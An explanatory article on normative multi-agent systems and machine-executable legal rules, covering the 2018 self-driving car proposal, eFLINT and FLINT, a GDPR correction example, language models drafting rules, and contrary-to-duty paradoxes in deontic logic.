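# Normative multi-agent systems for human control of autonomous artefacts in industry, public administration and banking

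## Norms, agents and the proposal that began with self-driving cars

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software components, machines and people that interact under explicit rules, which any of them can follow or break. Research on such systems combines two older subjects, the design of autonomous programs that have to work together and the study of rules in law, philosophy and sociology. Researchers in the field met at a symposium in 2005 and at seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in 2007, 2009 and 2012. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gathers the work of the 2012 seminar, including applications to data licensing, wireless grids and autonomous vehicles.

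The approach matters for human control because it keeps the rules in a separate text, which a person can read, dispute and change without reworking the program or trained model that operates the machine. In 2018 three researchers in the Netherlands proposed this arrangement for self-driving cars, and others have tried related designs in data exchanges, government casework and bank customer checks.

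### Agents and norms

An agent is a software component, machine or person that perceives, decides and acts within the system. Jones, Artikis and Pitt describe both artefacts and humans as components that do their work by interacting against a social, organisational or legal background. An autonomous artefact is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a self-driving taxi and a program that reorders warehouse stock overnight. The taxi's passenger and the warehouse manager are agents but not autonomous artefacts.

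A norm is a rule stating what an agent must, may or must not do, or what legal effect an act has. In a public library with a self-service desk, for example, the agents are the borrower, the lending machine and the librarian. One norm obliges the borrower to return a book within three weeks. She can break this norm by keeping the book longer, but the machine then records the overdue loan and charges a fee, which the librarian may waive if she was in hospital. The librarian, unlike the borrower, can also change the loan period.

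Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, include both features of the library in their definition. Agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, agents can modify them. They rejected an earlier definition by Jones and Carmo, which described a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms. They objected that this definition makes the agents part of the normative system and gives them no control over it.

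On this view, norms are soft constraints, so somebody has to watch what agents do and respond when they deviate. Boella and colleagues quote Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 complaint that designers of computer systems usually ruled out illegal behaviour in the specification, and so never specified what should happen when it occurred anyway. A lending machine designed this way can refuse to hand over an eleventh book, but it does nothing about a book that is two weeks late.

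Andrighetto and colleagues add that norms, like money and ownership, belong to social reality. Norms exist because people jointly accept them, but people can observe or change them only through a physical carrier, such as a coin, a deed or a computer record. A file of traffic rules in a car is such a carrier, and it has authority only to the extent that people accept it as a correct statement of the law.

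### Ability, permission and legal effect

Whether an agent can do something, whether it may do it, and whether the act takes legal effect are separate matters. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with an example from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple when only one partner belongs to the religion, unless both promise to raise their children in it. If a priest performs the ceremony without that promise, the marriage is valid, but he may face a reprimand or worse. He lacks permission but has the power, meaning the ability to change someone's legal position by an act. A priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony keeps the power but lacks the physical ability to use it.

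Power and permission can be separate in other ways too. In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich point out that under canon law a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but may no longer exercise them. Their example of permission without power is smoking where the rules allow it, because the smoker changes nobody's legal position.

Artikis and Sergot apply the distinctions to NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information over the internet. A consumer asks for a quote and accepts it. The merchant then sends the goods to an intermediary server, the consumer sends the server a payment order, and the server transfers the money and releases the goods. In their specification, a consumer can send a payment order for price P only if the available balance, including any overdraft, is at least P. This rule concerns ability,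 while separate rules about power determine when a contract exists between the two parties. Permissions and obligations form another layer, and the sanctions for ignoring them form a further one.

Much ordinary software merges these layers. Sileno and colleagues cite database privileges and access-control languages, in which denying permission for an action and preventing it are the same operation. This is harmless for a locked file but fails in markets that run on digital infrastructure, where the software authorises transactions one at a time and part of a fraudulent scheme may take place outside the platform. The fraud is then forbidden but still possible, and people mostly recognise it after it has happened.

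### The 2018 proposal

People in the Netherlands were already discussing human control of self-driving cars two years before the proposal. Connekt's press release *‘Meaningful human control’ should ground moral choices re automated driving* (2016) reported that experts at a series of seminars had advised that people should keep control over how the system behaves at all times. Meaningful human control means, roughly, that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that its actions can be traced to a person who is answerable for them.

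Wouter van Haaften, Tom van Engers and Robert Meijer (2018), in *A Normative Systems Perspective on Autonomous Systems*, started from the same principle and asked how a car would acquire the traffic rules. They observed that manufacturers were driving millions of test miles and training the cars' learning algorithms on data that included traffic accidents, in the hope that the cars would learn to avoid collisions, but doubted that this would be enough. Accident statistics describe human drivers. An automated car is not distracted by email, but it may have trouble with a situation that a person grasps in a split second, so its accidents may look quite different from those in the data.

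Their other reason is that if a car breaks a traffic rule and crashes, the party in control of it pays for the damage, and pays again if the same thing happens again. To avoid paying again, the manufacturer has to explain how the accident happened and how it will prevent another. Van Haaften and colleagues conclude that the software must be based on legislation and that the development of its driving skill must be fully transparent.

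The argument from liability supports a weaker conclusion than the proposal's. It shows only that a manufacturer needs an account of what the car did and which rule applied. A separate rule-based program could provide that account by checking and explaining the car's conduct, even if the car drove on a trained model alone.

The proposal has three phases. Before the authorities admit a car to the road, its software goes through millions of generated traffic situations, in addition to the regular tests for all cars, to establish that it behaves correctly and implements the rules properly. Because manufacturers update software regularly, each trip could begin with an internal check that the car's hardware and current software have both been admitted. The controller, the legal entity responsible for the car, releases it for use only after that check. During the drive, the software uses the sensors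 to build a picture of the surroundings, which it uses to constantly update a model of the car's legal position towards every road user whom the car's behaviour affects or might affect.

When a cyclist with right of way approaches a junction, the car owes her a duty to give way, which ends once she has passed. If a pedestrian then steps on to a crossing, the car owes the pedestrian a new duty. The proposal expresses these relations using the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme of legal positions. This third phase is the most technically demanding, because the software has to decide that a shape on the sensors counts as a cyclist and that she has priority before it can apply any rule. The proposal also covers only cases in which all goes well, and sets aside accidents and legal disputes.

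The car itself is not a party to these relations. Van Haaften and colleagues call the vehicles "instrumental agents" under the control of the manufacturer. Legally, several manufacturers may therefore be present at a busy junction through their cars. Liability can run between a manufacturer and its passengers, between two manufacturers, or between a manufacturer and anyone else on the road, and road authorities may have responsibilities of their own. Van Haaften and colleagues argue that software is not an autonomous entity even when it steers an autonomous vehicle, and that developers have little incentive to comply with the rules if nobody has to answer for the software. In support, they cite the car industry's emissions fraud, which went unnoticed in admission tests partly because the software was not transparent.

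The proposal requires two modelling tasks. The first is to turn the traffic rules in national legislation into software, for which the Dutch TRACS project had set a precedent in the early 1990s. According to the paper, this would take so much work that manufacturers might prefer to buy the rules as a finished product from certified IT companies. Many makes of car would then share one reading of the law, including any mistakes in it. The second task is to model transparency and accountability in the car's deep-learning module or "on top of it", so that investigators can reproduce an incident and a judge can assess it. The phrase "on top of it" allows for the separate checking program. The paper also sketches a four-step programme that starts with testing the law itself and ends with monitoring cars on the road.

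### A later version in Logical English

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, built a working system along similar lines to the 2018 paper, which they do not cite. They wrote the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions (170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates directly into the logic programming language Prolog. They simulated the traffic in NetLogo, a program for simulating many agents at once. A simulated car queries the rules to check whether a manoeuvre is permitted, and the system can give the answer and the steps behind it in English. They aim for a single code for human and automated drivers, so that people can question a car after a violation on the same grounds as a human driver.

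Rule 171 shows how the translation works. It requires drivers at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line to stop before the line and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. In the system, the car first stops because it is approaching a stop sign. At the line it requests permission to enter the junction, and a second rule determines whether it gets it. Rules like this one, which use MUST in capitals, restate legislation, and breaking one is an offence. Most of the others state what drivers should do, such as take extra care or look around. Programmers may have to supplement those with common-sense rules that the Code does not state.

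The simulated world consists of three roads and two junctions, one with a traffic light and one with stop signs. It contains cars, ambulances and pedestrians. Some of the cars have simulated human drivers, who react with delays and may speed. NetLogo enforces only physical limits, for instance that two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, while Prolog holds the legal ones. With the Prolog part switched off, the cars still drive and avoid each other, so ability and permission stay properly apart. (One word invites confusion. In these rules "can" means "has permission to", whereas Artikis and Sergot use "can" for physical ability.)

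Monitors represent cameras or the police. Each monitor covers one section of road and records a potential violation when a vehicle enters the junction on red without stopping. A second component, the validator, then checks whether the rules gave that vehicle permission. An ordinary car has no such permission, so the violation is punishable and can lead to a penalty. An ambulance may cross on red as long as it does not directly cause an accident, so the system classifies its violation as mitigated and imposes no penalty.

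Under this test, an excuse counts only if it is written as a permission. Sartor and colleagues themselves mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency and is not fined. Their rule would class that driver's violation as punishable unless someone had coded the emergency as a permission to speed.

The system uses no machine learning and assumes that all sensor readings are correct, so it does not have to solve the problem of recognising the cyclist. It also has no route planning, and cars turn at random. The paper demonstrates the design on small scenarios and gives no figures for accuracy or speed. It carries out the first modelling task in the 2018 proposal, but only for a short part of one country's code, and leaves the second for future work.

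Sartor and colleagues also raise a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. A human driver can decide on the spot to break a rule, weighing the delay, the danger and the likely fine. Nobody makes that decision during a drive in an automated car, so the manufacturer has to settle the car's general behaviour when it builds it. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles. In its case study of a car overtaking a cyclist, the experts consistently put safety first and treated compliance with regulations as flexible, depending on the context. Their answers do not represent the views of the public or the courts, but they are a reason not to program the traffic code as a set of limits that the car cannot cross.

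### From roads to factories, agencies and banks

Van Haaften and colleagues wrote about vehicles. They remark that human control is a challenge for all autonomous systems, but do not extend their three phases to factories, public agencies or banks. The wider claim comes from other sources. *Normative Systems* quotes Jones and Sergot's 1993 position that law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation can be described in the same way at a suitable level of abstraction. In *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) made a general case for "normware", computational artefacts that specify norms, without tying it to driving. Van Engers co-authored both 2018 papers.

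Much of the argument about cars still applies in industry, public administration and banking. A program that orders parts, assesses a benefit claim or blocks a payment does things that the law regulates when people do them, and it may act before anyone can check. Records of past cases show what staff did, including their mistakes. A program trained on those records learns the pattern of the decisions but not the rule behind them, which a citizen who contests a refusal will want to know. The idea of the instrumental agent also applies, since the factory, agency or bank is responsible for what its program does.

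Traffic stops being a good model when rules come from several sources. Everyone on a country's roads is subject to one public code, so Sartor and colleagues could start from a published document with numbered rules. A factory's purchasing program is subject to safety and trade law, separate contracts with each supplier, and spending limits that management may have changed recently. A benefits agency has both its statute and internal instructions, which may lag behind the statute. A bank's own risk policy may exclude a customer whom the law allows it to accept.

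Artikis and Sergot give a small example of such a mismatch. The NetBill protocol may permit a merchant to quote any price, while the merchant's designers forbid it to quote below cost. A quote below cost then complies with the protocol but breaks the internal policy, so whoever judges it has to know which of the two they are applying. Boella and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, in a community where each resource provider has its own normative system. They leave open how one system can authorise access in another, and how global policies should regulate local ones. In such a setting, a norm specification (a formal, executable text that states one interpretation of a law, contract or policy) would have to record who issued each rule and whom it binds. Unlike traffic rules, some of these rules will also be confidential.

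Power matters more in offices and banks than on the road, because offices and banks do much of their work through acts that change legal positions, such as accepting a quote or granting a permit. A car that runs a red light commits a violation but exercises no power. If the purchasing program places an order above its spending limit, it acts without permission, as the priest did. The order may still bind the company, depending on the law of agency and the contract, and the company then cannot withdraw without the supplier's consent.

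## Turning legal texts into rules a machine can run

Before a purchasing program can comply with a spending limit, somebody has to decide what the limit means, for instance whether it includes tax and whether two orders to one supplier on the same day count as one. Somebody also has to decide whether a message the program sent was an order or a request for a price. The remaining step, comparing the amount with the limit, is arithmetic.

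*eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls these steps interpretation, qualification and assessment. eFLINT is a programming language for norms that researchers in Amsterdam have been developing since 2019.

### Interpretation, qualification and assessment

Interpretation is the human decision about what a legal text means, and it produces a norm specification. Qualification is the decision that a concrete fact or act falls under a legal category. It depends on the setting, since a raised arm counts as a request to speak in a classroom but as a bid at an auction. Assessment applies the norm specification to the qualified facts to find duties, permissions and violations.

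Interpretation and qualification need legal judgement, and the parties may dispute either in court. Assessment is the part a computer can do alone, once people have expressed the facts of the case and their reading of the law in formal terms.

Software can do some of the qualifying, but only because a person has done it in advance. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes an auction in which a short piece of code counts every raised hand as a bid on the object on display. The programmer has then qualified all future raised hands at once, and someone who was only waving to a friend has to dispute the code's classification.

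### Hohfeld's pairs

Wesley Hohfeld, whose scheme the 2018 proposal for cars used, observed that a legal position always involves two parties. If a borrower has a duty to repay a bank, the bank has a claim to the repayment. If the bank can cancel the loan after three missed payments, it has a power, and the borrower has the matching liability. Liability here means that someone else can change your legal position whether you agree or not, rather than that you must pay for damage.

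Two further pairs describe the absence of a duty or a power. A person with a privilege has no duty to do or avoid something, and the other party has no claim. A person with an immunity is safe from a change because the other party has no power to make it. *Formalizing the FLINT Ontology* (Goossens, 2024) illustrates all four pairs with a mother and child. The mother can impose a duty to clean the room while the child is at home, but not once the child has left the house.

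FLINT, the language on which eFLINT is based, keeps only the duty-claim and power-liability pairs. Its designers treat a privilege as the absence of a duty and an immunity as the absence of a power. Goossens points out that this does not quite work for privilege. A person who is free to do something must also have no duty to refrain from it, and FLINT cannot express a duty to refrain because it describes only acts that people perform.

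eFLINT has a related gap. It treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so a programmer cannot distinguish an act that a law expressly forbids from one that no rule has yet allowed. For the same reason, a specification cannot contain an open conflict between a permission and a prohibition, which matters when rules need an order of priority.

### Filling in the frames

Robert van Doesburg and Tom van Engers developed FLINT (Formal Language for the Interpretation of Normative Texts) together with a method called Calculemus, and the Dutch research organisation TNO now builds on both. The method starts from a task, such as granting a benefit, and divides it into acts. For each act, a legal expert finds the relevant sentences in the law and copies fragments of them into a frame, a form with fixed fields.

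An act frame has fields for who acts, on what, towards whom and under which preconditions, and for the facts the act creates or ends. A fact frame holds a statement that is true or false, or a person or thing that plays a part. A duty frame is a fact frame with two extra fields, the holder and the claimant.

Goossens shows how this works with two library rules. Members without outstanding fines can borrow books, and members who borrow a book must return it. In the act frame for lending, the librarian is the actor and the member is the recipient. The preconditions come from the rule about fines. The act creates a fact (the book is on loan) and a duty (the member must return it). Returning the book is a second act, which ends both.

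The original wording of the fines rule is passive and does not mention a librarian. The frame needs an actor, so whoever fills it in has to interpret the rule slightly to supply one. Real statutes very often leave the official unnamed, and it can matter a great deal which one is meant. Earlier work on FLINT aimed for a one-to-one match between the legal text and the frames. Goossens gives up that aim, because a norm may combine several provisions with an expert's additions.

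Programmers also have to add details, even though software can translate a FLINT frame into eFLINT code that runs. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller illustrate this with a frame for conducting a marriage. The frame has a field for the spouses, but "valid marriage" is a yes-or-no fact, so the resulting program can record that a valid marriage exists but not whose it is. The programmer can assume there is only one couple when modelling a single historical case, but has to attach the spouses to the fact if the program is for a registry office.

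### States, acts and violations

eFLINT represents a legal situation as a state, which is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Acts and events add or remove facts and so lead to a new state. Computer scientists call such a model a transition system. Duties and possible acts are themselves facts in the state, so one person's act can create a duty for another or enable her to act, and this is how the language represents power.

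Someone may perform an act if its preconditions hold. Performing it when they do not hold is a violation, but the act still takes effect. If the purchasing program orders above its limit, the order creates a duty to pay the supplier, and the interpreter (the program that runs eFLINT code) reports a violation. Van Binsbergen and colleagues introduced this behaviour in the third version of the language, in 2023, to separate power from permission. Before that, programmers needed a special instruction to force the effects of a forbidden act. Programmers can still make an act's effects depend on permission where the law treats an unauthorised act as void.

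Every duty comes with violation conditions, and its holder breaks the duty if any one of them holds while the duty exists. A sequence of permitted acts can therefore still contain a violation. In an example from the 2020 paper, Bob asks his parent Alice for help with his homework, which creates a duty for her, but she helps him only after the deadline.

By default, the interpreter treats a fact as false if nobody has entered it and no rule produces it. This is risky for facts such as whether a customer has objected to something. A programmer can instead declare a type of fact "open". The interpreter then stops when it needs such a fact and requests an answer, so a person can make the qualification while the system is running.

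Whether a computer can assess a case unambiguously also depends on the language the rules are written in. The running example in Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen's *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (2025) includes a rule that an administrator controls every dataset that nobody else controls. After Amy took control of a set of X-rays, the original eFLINT interpreter still listed the administrator as a controller, and renaming the type "user" to "agent" reversed the answer. The way the interpreter handled "not" caused the problem. Esterhuyse and colleagues fixed it by translating eFLINT into Clingo, an established logic programming language that defines negation precisely.

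### Article 16 of the GDPR, state by state

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". The controller, the organisation that collects and uses the data, must make the correction. A controller may have processors, which store or handle data on its behalf.

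Van Binsbergen and colleagues formalised the article in 2020, as part of a study with two Dutch banks. They read it as two powers and a duty:

- The person whose data are wrong (the data subject) has the power to demand a correction, if a processor uses data about her that are inaccurate for their purpose.
- Her demand creates a duty for the controller, with her as the claimant. Undue delay violates it.
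- The controller has the power to end the duty once all its processors use accurate data about her for that purpose.

A lawyer could dispute some of the choices in this reading. The article does not mention a demand, so one could argue that the duty begins as soon as the data are wrong. The code also ties the duty to a purpose rather than to a particular item of data. If the bank has both Alice's address and her date of birth wrong for the same purpose, a second demand adds nothing, because a state is a set that already contains the duty. However, the bank cannot end the duty until both are right.

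In the following scenario, Alice is a customer of a bank, and a data company stores her address for the bank's customer checks.

| State | What has just happened | Relevant facts | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | The company uses Alice's address, which is accurate | Alice has no power to demand a correction |
| 1 | Alice moves house | The company still uses the old address, now inaccurate | Alice has the power to demand a correction |
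| 2 | Alice demands a correction | As before | The bank has a duty to Alice, and she has a claim |
| 3 | Someone reports undue delay | The delay is now a fact | The bank is in violation of its duty |
| 4 | The company switches to the new address | All data in use are accurate; the delay is still a fact | The bank is still in violation, but has the power to end the duty |
| 5 | The bank declares the data corrected | The delay is no longer a fact | The bank has no duty |

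The model treats moving house as an event rather than an act because the GDPR attaches no legal meaning to relocation itself. None of the acts in the published code removes an old address, so the change from state 3 to state 4 has to come from outside as a direct update of the facts. The current facts in state 5 do not show that the bank was ever late. This is visible only in the trace, the recorded sequence of states and transitions, so an auditor needs the whole trace.

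Somebody also has to decide when state 3 begins. In the 2020 design, the claimant can start a timer when the duty arises and report the delay when she thinks the bank has had long enough. Her report is one party's qualification, and the bank may well disagree.

The scenario also shows the practical effect of the 2023 change. Suppose Alice demands a correction in state 0, when her address is right. If a programmer moved the 2020 code to the current version without adapting it, her demand would count as a violation but would still create a duty for the bank. The bank could end that duty at once, because all the data are accurate. Most lawyers would probably prefer that an unfounded demand create no duty, and the programmer would have to add that as a condition on the effect.

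### Giving "undue delay" a number

Lawyers call terms like "undue delay" open-textured, because the legislator has deliberately left their exact meaning to later decisions. A contract or an internal policy can supply a more exact meaning. Suppose the bank promises its customers a correction within fourteen days. A programmer can put this promise in a separate file, without changing the file that contains the GDPR rules. The new file records the day of each demand, calculates the deadline and adds a condition to the duty, so that the bank also violates it if the deadline has passed.

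Esterhuyse and colleagues use a numerical deadline of this kind for a different duty, which requires anyone who opens a dataset to notify its controller within ten time steps. When Bob opens the X-rays at time 9, the interpreter creates a duty with deadline 19, and he violates it if time 19 passes before he sends the notice. eFLINT has no clock of its own, so the surrounding system has to report that the time has passed.

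The separate file relies on a feature from *Dynamic generation of access control policies from social policies* (van Binsbergen, Kebede and colleagues, 2021), which added it for a network of hospitals that share data on a rare brain cancer in children. A few lines of code link the terms in the network's agreement to those in the GDPR, so that donors count as data subjects, member institutions as controllers and research projects as purposes. Another line makes supplying a dataset to the network count as collecting personal data under the GDPR. A hospital may not supply a dataset that includes the data of even one donor who has not consented. The team tried this on simulated requests and did not have to edit the GDPR specification.

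Adding a precondition can only make an act harder to perform lawfully, and adding a condition for violation can only make a duty easier to break. Even with the fourteen-day rule, Alice could still report undue delay after ten days, because the original condition remains. If the bank wants to rule out violations before fourteen days, its programmer has to replace the GDPR definition. eFLINT allows this, but a lawyer would need to determine whether a contract may weaken a statutory right.

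### Other languages for legal rules

eFLINT is one of several languages for writing legal rules as code. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller compare it with others, and the table below largely follows their account, which is that of one language's designers writing about the alternatives.

| Language | Made for | How it represents the law |
|---|---|---|
| Catala | Calculations in law, such as taxes | Functions with exceptions; no built-in permissions, duties or powers |
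| RegelSpraak | Dutch tax law | Calculation rules in a restricted natural language; no built-in permissions, duties or powers |
| Symboleo | Contracts | Duties and powers, with the stages of a contract built in |
| InstAL | Institutions in multi-agent systems | Duties and powers, which a logic solver processes |
| LegalRuleML | Storing and exchanging legal rules | A markup format for obligations, permissions and rules with exceptions; needs separate software to reason |
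| eFLINT | Laws, contracts and policies together | Duties, powers and permissions that change with each act |

The choice of language depends mostly on what people need to know from the law. Someone who wants to know how much tax she owes needs a calculation, and lawyers and programmers can write its rules together in Catala or RegelSpraak. Catala's developers have also studied calculations with dates, an area where eFLINT is weak. But a function that returns an amount does not by itself record who owes what to whom, or who can change it. A language with duties and powers therefore fits Alice's demand better.

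Symboleo is probably easier to use for a contract because it already defines what it means for a contract to be in force. eFLINT leaves such definitions to the user, but it can combine a contract with the statute behind it. InstAL is close to eFLINT in concepts and technique, but its designers made it mainly to model institutions, while eFLINT's designers also want to check the software that organisations run.

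No language in the table does everything, so van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller see eFLINT's future as an intermediate layer. Lawyers would write in something readable, such as FLINT frames or a restricted form of English, and software would translate the result into eFLINT and then into a solver's input.

### Language models as drafters

Writing specifications by hand is slow, and legislators produce new rules all the time. FLINT's editor already uses language processing software to propose frames, which a legal expert then completes and corrects. Several recent experiments used a large language model for the harder task of drafting the formal rules.

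Language models usually produce code that runs. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned the data breach notification laws of 13 US states into Python classes. Nearly all of the code compiled, and precision and recall were high for most of the attributes that the researchers checked. These scores measure how well the code captures the parts of a provision, so a program could score well and still apply the provision wrongly.

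*Know Your Limits* (2026) comes closer to testing the legal result. The models wrote code that classified legal reasoning problems using Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. When code failed, the researchers sent it back to the model with the error message. After these repairs, all of Claude's code was usable, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong.

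*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four test statements that a model from January 2024 translated into code. Three of the translations ran and passed as correct although they were wrong. In one, about a satellite and the International Space Station, the code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would return zero metres for two points when one is 400 kilometres directly above the other. The model also left out time unless someone explicitly asked for it, which would break a rule about undue delay. Newer models will translate better, as the paper predicts, but people will find mistakes like these only if they run a case where the right and wrong readings give different results.

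In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one sentence of a policy, and the researchers tested the draft on six cases the model had not seen. All five runs ended with a rule that passed every case, three at the first attempt and two after the model repaired a syntax error. One sentence of policy is much easier to turn into a rule than a statute with cross-references and exceptions.

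In the same study, conventional checking software found every structural fault that the researchers had planted in sets of rules. When language models reviewed code and prompts containing 64 rules, they found a rule that could never apply only two or three times out of ten. However, the conventional software cannot tell whether a rule matches the law. Checking that requires test cases, and whoever writes the expected answer to a test case has to interpret the law. If a model drafts the rule, the lawyer's work shifts to the test cases. A model that also wrote those cases could repeat its misreading of the law in them.

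### The objection that formalising freezes the law

Legislators write "undue delay" so that people can take the circumstances into account. Two weeks may be a reasonable time to correct a misspelt street name but far too long to correct a wrong blood group in a hospital record. A specification with a fixed deadline treats both errors alike. It also applies one interpretation to everybody, whereas officials might have interpreted the phrase differently and learned from each other's cases.

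The reply is that an organisation's software contains interpretations of the law in any case, and often nobody has written them down. According to Goossens, the organisation then cannot give legal reasons for a decision, programmers fill gaps in the law without noticing that they are interpreting it, and nobody knows which lines of code to update when the law changes. He relates this to the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which officials read the law so strictly that small formal mistakes led to demands for full repayment.

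A specification records how a legal text has been interpreted, so people can find that interpretation and link it to the sentence it came from. Van Binsbergen's *Reflections on the design and application of eFLINT* (2022) treats different interpretations of a term such as "undue delay" as replaceable parts with version numbers. A later prototype stored many interpretations side by side and linked them to fragments of the legal source.

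This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can revise the reading, but it still falls short in practice. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller concede that eFLINT is unsuitable for lawyers without programming experience, and that neither interpreter can yet report how a fact came to be true. In their own auction example, the text says that Bob owes 140 for a watch, while the code beside it makes him owe 180. The slip is harmless there, but it shows how easily an explanation can fail to match the running rule. Replacing a reading can also be difficult, because a new definition may break other rules that use it, and the researchers have not yet shown how to move cases in progress to a changed specification.

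Version numbers also don't help the patient with the wrong blood group, whose case needs a different answer under the same version. For her, the term "undue delay" has to stay open. A hospital could still use the fourteen days as the deadline for a member of staff to look at the request, and let that person decide what counts as undue delay.

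## Exceptions, conflicts and duties already broken

Most of the rules discussed so far give somebody a duty when a condition holds, but an organisation needs more than that. Many rules have exceptions, such as the one that lets an ambulance cross a junction on red. Rules from different sources can conflict, as when a contract requires a company to keep quiet about an incident that the law requires it to report. Other rules apply only after a violation, such as those on what a bank must do once its customers' data have leaked. Logicians have worked on these problems since the middle of the twentieth century and have found rules about what to do after a violation surprisingly hard to write down.

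### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) traces its best-known version, standard deontic logic, to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. This version adds the symbol O, for "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic. If p stands for "the bank deletes the file", then Op means that the bank must delete it. O¬p means that it must not, and ¬O¬p means that it may. Two axioms do most of the work:

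- **Axiom K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too.
- **Axiom D:** ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). A thing and its opposite are never both obligatory.

The logic also counts every logical truth as obligatory. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, call it an unusually simple and elegant theory, but its simplicity has odd results. From "you ought to mail the letter" it derives "you ought to mail the letter or burn it", and burning the letter would satisfy the second obligation. Logicians usually blame this puzzle on how people use the word "or". They have found it harder to explain away a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

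### A data leak in four lines

*Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) restates Chisholm's example, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. Jones does not go. The duty not to tell them is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because somebody has broken another one.

Three simplified rules for a bank follow the same pattern. The bank must not let customer data leak. If there is no leak, it must not alert the regulator. If there is a leak, it must alert the regulator. A leak has occurred. In the table, L stands for "customer data leak" and A for "the bank alerts the regulator".

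| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬L | Rule against leaks |
| 2 | O(¬L → ¬A) | Rule against false alarms |
| 3 | L → OA | Rule on reporting leaks |
| 4 | L | Fact |
| 5 | O(¬L → ¬A) → (O¬L → O¬A) | Axiom K |
| 6 | O¬L → O¬A | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬A | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | OA | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | OA ∧ O¬A | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ¬(OA ∧ O¬A) | Axiom D |

Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other, although any compliance officer would find the three rules sensible. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that used it could also derive a duty to publish the customers' passwords. The contradiction comes from line 7, where the bank acquires a duty to stay silent because there ought to have been no leak.

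Rewriting line 2 as ¬L → O¬A gives it the same form as line 3 and removes the contradiction. But in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is automatically true, so after a leak the new rule would follow from line 4, no matter what duty the rule contained.

The other option, changing line 3 to O(L → A), is worse. That formula already follows from line 1, and so does O(L → ¬A), which requires the bank to stay silent if there is a leak. The logic therefore cannot distinguish a rule on reporting leaks from a rule on hiding them.

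*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists solutions proposed over half a century. One is to attach times to obligations, so that the bank must stay silent before the leak and speak after it. eFLINT can handle the case similarly, because a leak is an event that can create a duty in the next state. Attaching times does not help if the violation and the fallback duty occur together. For example, a bank may forbid its staff to send customer data by e-mail, but require them to encrypt the data if they do so anyway.

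In 2017, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported a conflict between some of the conditions in José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic for contrary-to-duty obligations. Carmo and Jones revised the logic in 2022, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) continues the discussion.

### Norms as rules with inputs and outputs

Standard deontic logic treats a norm as a sentence that is true or false, which is why axiom K applies to it. The logician David Makinson argued in 1999 for separating norms from the obligations they produce. He and Leendert van der Torre developed this idea into input/output logic in 2000. A norm in this logic is a rule that pairs a condition with a requirement. The rules take facts as input and produce obligations as output. A bank can adopt, repeal or break a rule, but the rule is neither true nor false.

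The bank's three rules then look like this:

- (always, no leak)
- (no leak, no alert)
- (leak, alert)

When the input is the fact that data have leaked, the output contains two obligations, "no leak" and "alert". The rule against false alarms produces nothing, because only a fact could trigger it and "no leak" is an obligation here. No contradiction arises, since the conflict between the obligation "no leak" and the facts is a violation. Liao and colleagues, who build on this approach, filter such an obligation out of the recommendation because nobody can act on it any more.

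The solution depends on not using outputs as inputs. Versions of the logic that let obligations trigger further rules need an extra step that first sets aside any rule the facts have already violated.

The restriction also has a drawback, because a system that never chains obligations cannot reach some conclusions that people ordinarily draw. Most people would conclude that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming because he ought to go, even before he has decided anything. Suppose a bank must move its customers' data to a new server by Friday and, if it moves the data, must warn the customers in advance. A program that waits until the data has been moved will produce the duty to warn too late. The programmer can avoid this by tying the warning to the planned move. Liao and colleagues accept the restriction because chaining causes paradoxes and takes more computation.

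### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic uses rules that hold unless something defeats them, along with a list of which rules are stronger than others. It draws a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and stronger rules defeat every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion. If two opposing rules apply and neither is stronger, it draws neither conclusion.

Liao and colleagues mention an exception to client confidentiality that shows how this works:

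- **General ban:** an adviser must not disclose what a client tells her.
- **Exception:** she may disclose it if the client is a danger to himself or others.
- **Priority:** the exception is stronger than the ban.

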